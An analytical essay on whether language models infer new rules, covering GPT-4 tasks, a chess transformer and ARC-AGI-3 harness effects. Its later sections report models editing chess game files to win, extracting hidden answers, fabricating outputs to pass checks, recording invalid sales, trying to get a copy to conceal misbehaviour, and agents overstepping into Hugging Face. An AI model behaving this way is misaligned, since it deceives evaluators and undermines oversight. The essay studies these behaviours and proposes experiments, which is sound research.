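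GPT-4's drawings are more informative. The team asked it to write code that drew objects upside down or rotated. It often drew a house the usual way up, even when it put a test line in the correct flipped position. It drew other objects, such as a unicorn and a cake, badly. So in one experiment, the model sometimes kept its drawing skill but followed the old convention, and sometimes lost the skill.

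GPT-4 did better with rules that are in common use. It added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to the ordinary base 10. Sixteen worked examples in the prompt raised its accuracy from 38.6% to 88.4% in base 9 and from 60.2% to 99.9% in base 8, so it was evidently more capable of following the rule than it had shown when given only a description.

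These results describe models from 2023 and say little about what current ones can do.

### A chess network that sees only the position

Some of the same questions arise for a model that is never told the rules. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) describes a transformer, the type of network most language models use, trained to play chess without search. It reads a position as a line of text and outputs a move. It was trained on more than 500 million positions, each labelled with the move rated best by Stockfish, a very strong chess program. The text has no place to name a variant, so the network can detect a rule change only if the position looks different.

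The team tested the network on two variants. Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back row and keeps the usual goal. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The network played tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, or of a related program that supports Horde. It also played people and other programs on the website Lichess.

| Variant | Legal moves in play | Place among six programs | Share of Lichess players rated below it |
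| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard chess | 99.92% | 3rd | 48.5% |
| Chess960 | 99.36% | 5th | 42.9% |
| Horde | 95.96% | 6th | 8.4% |

The network's ability to make legal moves carried over almost completely, but its ability to choose good ones did not. In artificial positions with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% of its moves were legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice.

Horde is a weak test of whether the network can change its objective, even though White has no king for Black to checkmate. The paper's table of results implies that the network won 45 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White. (The text gives 76 wins as Black, which appears to be the total for both colours.) Mészáros and colleagues see its play as Black as a sign that it learned captures are good in Horde. But winning material is good in ordinary chess too, so a network still playing ordinary chess would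 win some of these games.

### Games whose rules the model has to work out

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released a benchmark of 135 small computer games, most of them private, that gives the player no rules (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The prompt includes "Your goal is to win", but doesn't explain what the controls do or what counts as winning. In one game, an example in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. The player has to discover this by experimenting.

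Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. This is why it says that humans can solve 100% of the games.

The score depends on how many actions the model takes compared with a fairly efficient human:

level score = (human's actions / model's actions)²

A model earns a small bonus for beating the human and scores zero on any level it doesn't finish. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last a third. A model would score 4% if it finished every game with five times as many actions as the human, and 6.7% if it matched the human on the first level of every game but never got further. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto takes a score of 7.8% to mean that the model solved fewer than one game in ten, but the formula doesn't support that reading.

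The best score at release was 0.50%, and it rose quickly.

| Model | What the model keeps between moves | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at release | Its replies | 0.50% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, official test | Its notes | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, official test, July 2026 | Its notes | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own test, July 2026 | Its reasoning and summaries of earlier play | 38.3% |
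| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness, September 2026 | Its notes | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness, September 2026 | Its reasoning and summaries of earlier play | 99.9% |

### What the harness keeps

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and assembles the text the model receives before each move. Models like these reason at length before they reply. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. If a model works out on its tenth move that a certain pattern means "must differ", the adapter keeps that conclusion available, whereas under the Standard harness the model has to write it down or discover it again.

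OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels when it kept its reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the resulting benchmark score of 38.3% with the official 7.8%. That is nearly a fivefold rise, but OpenAI's title says the score tripled, so the two figures probably come from different sets of games.

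GPT-6 Astra shows the same effect. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than the 62.7% it scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but these scores come from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra's 62.7% is still a large gain over Sol's 7.8%.

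According to The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet responded to OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol by saying that a harness made for the benchmark is off limits, while general settings available to every customer are acceptable. This distinction seems sensible, because a specially built harness can contain its designers' knowledge of the games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with a hand-built one, but in another game it scored 0% both ways.

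Each of GPT-6 Astra's scores is strong evidence that a language model can now work out and use unfamiliar rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model described the games' mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. The model took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

Some of the improvement since March may come from training on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public. On Witness, a separate private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it could state the hidden rules before it had moved at all. It did worse than Opus 4.8, though, in a game with a more unusual combination of rules. GPT-4 had a similar weakness in base 9. The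 Witness results are consistent with training on similar games, but they don't prove that Anthropic did this.

*DiG-bench* (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on text-based games with and without the rules in the prompt, which helps separate finding the rules from using them. The model failed one game even with the rules, so its problem there can't have been only failing to discover them. The paper also rebuilt five ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text, and on these versions, people no longer needed fewer steps than the model. People's lead on the original games may therefore have depended partly on seeing shapes on a grid, although the text versions couldn't reproduce the spatial puzzles exactly.

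None of this shows whether a model is pursuing the task in its prompt or what its training rewarded. In ARC-AGI-3, the prompt instructs the model to win and the benchmark gives points for completed levels, so a model that acted only to get points would normally play the same way as one that followed the instruction. Telling them apart requires a case where a model can score well without doing the task.

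### Told to win at chess

In a 2025 study summarised in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), the AI safety organisation Palisade Research had language models play chess against Stockfish, and the models were losing. Some were reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before they answer. In a substantial share of trials, these models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek's R1, changed the files that held the game instead of accepting a loss. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried something similar only after a hint that normal play would not succeed.

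Ignorance of chess is unlikely to explain why a model edits the position in its own favour. To do that, it must have some idea of which positions are good for it, and the rules of chess plainly don't include editing files.

The ambiguity of the instruction is a more serious problem. People who hear "win" in this setting assume that it means winning by legal moves. A model with access to a computer and a single stated goal could take the word to include other ways of winning, and it would then be following the instruction as it understood it. The difference between the two groups of models suggests that reasoning training plays a part, but it could also mean that the older models were less likely to think of those other ways without help. The groups differ in too many ways to tell from this study which explanation is right.

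The study also deliberately put the models in this conflict, so its results don't show how often they would act this way in ordinary use.

### A score that depends on what counts as success

The same problem affects attempts to measure what models can do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

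| How METR counts detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

The first and last rows are like scores for the same game under two sets of rules. The model does far better if only the recorded result counts than if it also has to solve the task in the permitted way.

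The lowest figure may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it properly. Leaving those attempts out avoids assuming that it couldn't, but then several of the longest and most informative tasks have no data, so the interval in the middle row is very wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

METR also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so unclear instructions may explain some of the cheating. However, OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, which is hard to explain as confusion about what the rules allowed. Those incidents happened inside OpenAI, not in the time-horizon tasks, so they don't explain why the model cheated on those tasks.

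### Varying the training and the instruction

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested the effects of training and instructions more directly in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They built eight situations that allow specification gaming, in which a model can score well by doing something its developers or users don't want.

In one test, the model has to complete several short tasks, but the file that should describe one of them is empty. According to the prompt, the evaluation will only loosely check that every task has an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 looked at the checking code and then made up a summary of an article it had never seen. In another test, a customer-service model is supposed to give each customer a link for rating its performance. The researchers measured how much more often it left out the link for angry customers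 than for satisfied ones.

This comparison helps control for misunderstanding, because a model that misread or sometimes forgot the instruction should leave out the link about equally often for both kinds of customer. But the researchers count a negative difference as zero, so chance alone can produce a small positive rate.

To study training, they compared four pairs of openly available models. The second model in each pair had gone through reinforcement learning on problems, including maths and coding, whose answers a program can check. In every pair, the second model gamed the specification more often than the first, by between 32% and 170%. These are relative increases, so a rise from 20% to 30% would count as 50%. In the pair with the smallest increase, the first model had already learned to imitate the output of reasoning models. On average, the rate of gaming rose by 301% in the coding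 situations and 43% in the others.

Part of this increase may come from greater skill. Some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder situations to exploit anything, so any tendency to cheat wouldn't have shown up there.

The team then changed the instruction to explicitly forbid the relevant exploit. This lowered the rate for every model tested except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. The rate fell almost to zero in a situation where the model could reach its sales quota by recording invalid sales. It fell much less in the coding situations, where one of the tests expects a wrong answer and the prompt forbids writing code just to satisfy particular tests.

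A clearer instruction nearly solved the problem in the sales case, which could mean that the original instruction was ambiguous or that the model had a learned habit that a clear instruction can override. The coding result is evidence that ambiguity isn't the whole explanation, but it isn't conclusive. The researchers count any program that passes all the tests as gaming, even if the model took the faulty test as a correction to the problem description.

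Giving the model an acceptable way to fail also helped in some cases. An instruction to skip any task the model couldn't do cut the rate of made-up answers in the data-entry situation to below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. The same approach worked less well for coding.

Careless reading of the instructions looks like the weakest of the three explanations for why models gamed the tests. If it were the cause, more reasoning should have reduced the gaming. Instead, all six models with adjustable reasoning gamed the tests more often at high effort than at low effort, although for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models complicate this pattern, because they had their highest or joint-highest rates with no reasoning at all.

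### Ambiguity, habit or misunderstanding

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the effect comes from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning that such training produces. If rewarded exploits are the cause, the original fault is goal misspecification, because the training checks accepted answers they should have rejected. If the style of reasoning is the cause, the checks may have been right every time, and the model still learned to raise its score where the score and the task differ. That would be close to goal misgeneralisation, because when the checks are always right, solving a problem and passing its check earn the same reward.

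Results from a later model suggest that developers can reduce the problem, whatever its cause. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. If the result holds up elsewhere, training capable models doesn't inevitably make them overstep often. But OpenAI designed the test with a known incident in mind and reported the result itself, and the two models differ in too many ways to identify what caused the improvement.

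A more decisive experiment would vary both the reward and the instruction. Researchers could train two copies of one model on the same coding problems, using automatic checks that accept some exploits for one copy and reject all exploits for the other. They would then give both copies new problems, with and without an explicit ban on exploits, and ask each copy which solutions the ban allows.

| If exploits come mainly from | Copies A and B without the ban | Effect of the ban |
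| --- | --- | --- |
| An ambiguous instruction | About the same rate | Both fall close to zero |
| Exploits that training rewarded | A has the higher rate | A probably stays above B |
| Reasoning training in general | Both exceed the original model | Both may stay above the original model |
| Misunderstanding the rule | Mistakes lower the score about as often as they raise it | Little change, and wrong answers about what the ban allows |

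The causes could combine, and a ban might suppress a habit completely in the situations that researchers think to test. The experiment would therefore need kinds of exploits that neither copy had encountered in training, and a general ban that doesn't name them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues make a similar point about their own bans, which name the exact exploit in each situation. They expect such instructions to help less in real use, where nobody can list every exploit beforehand.

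The instructions given during training could matter too. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Tan and colleagues that deliberately prompting for an unwanted trait during training can suppress it later. One possible reason is that if the training prompt asks for an exploit, the reward reinforces following the prompt, so the model need not learn to use exploits when the prompt doesn't ask for them. To test whether the same reward produces different behaviour under different instructions, researchers could add a third copy to the experiment, with copy A's rewards and a training prompt that openly permits the exploits.
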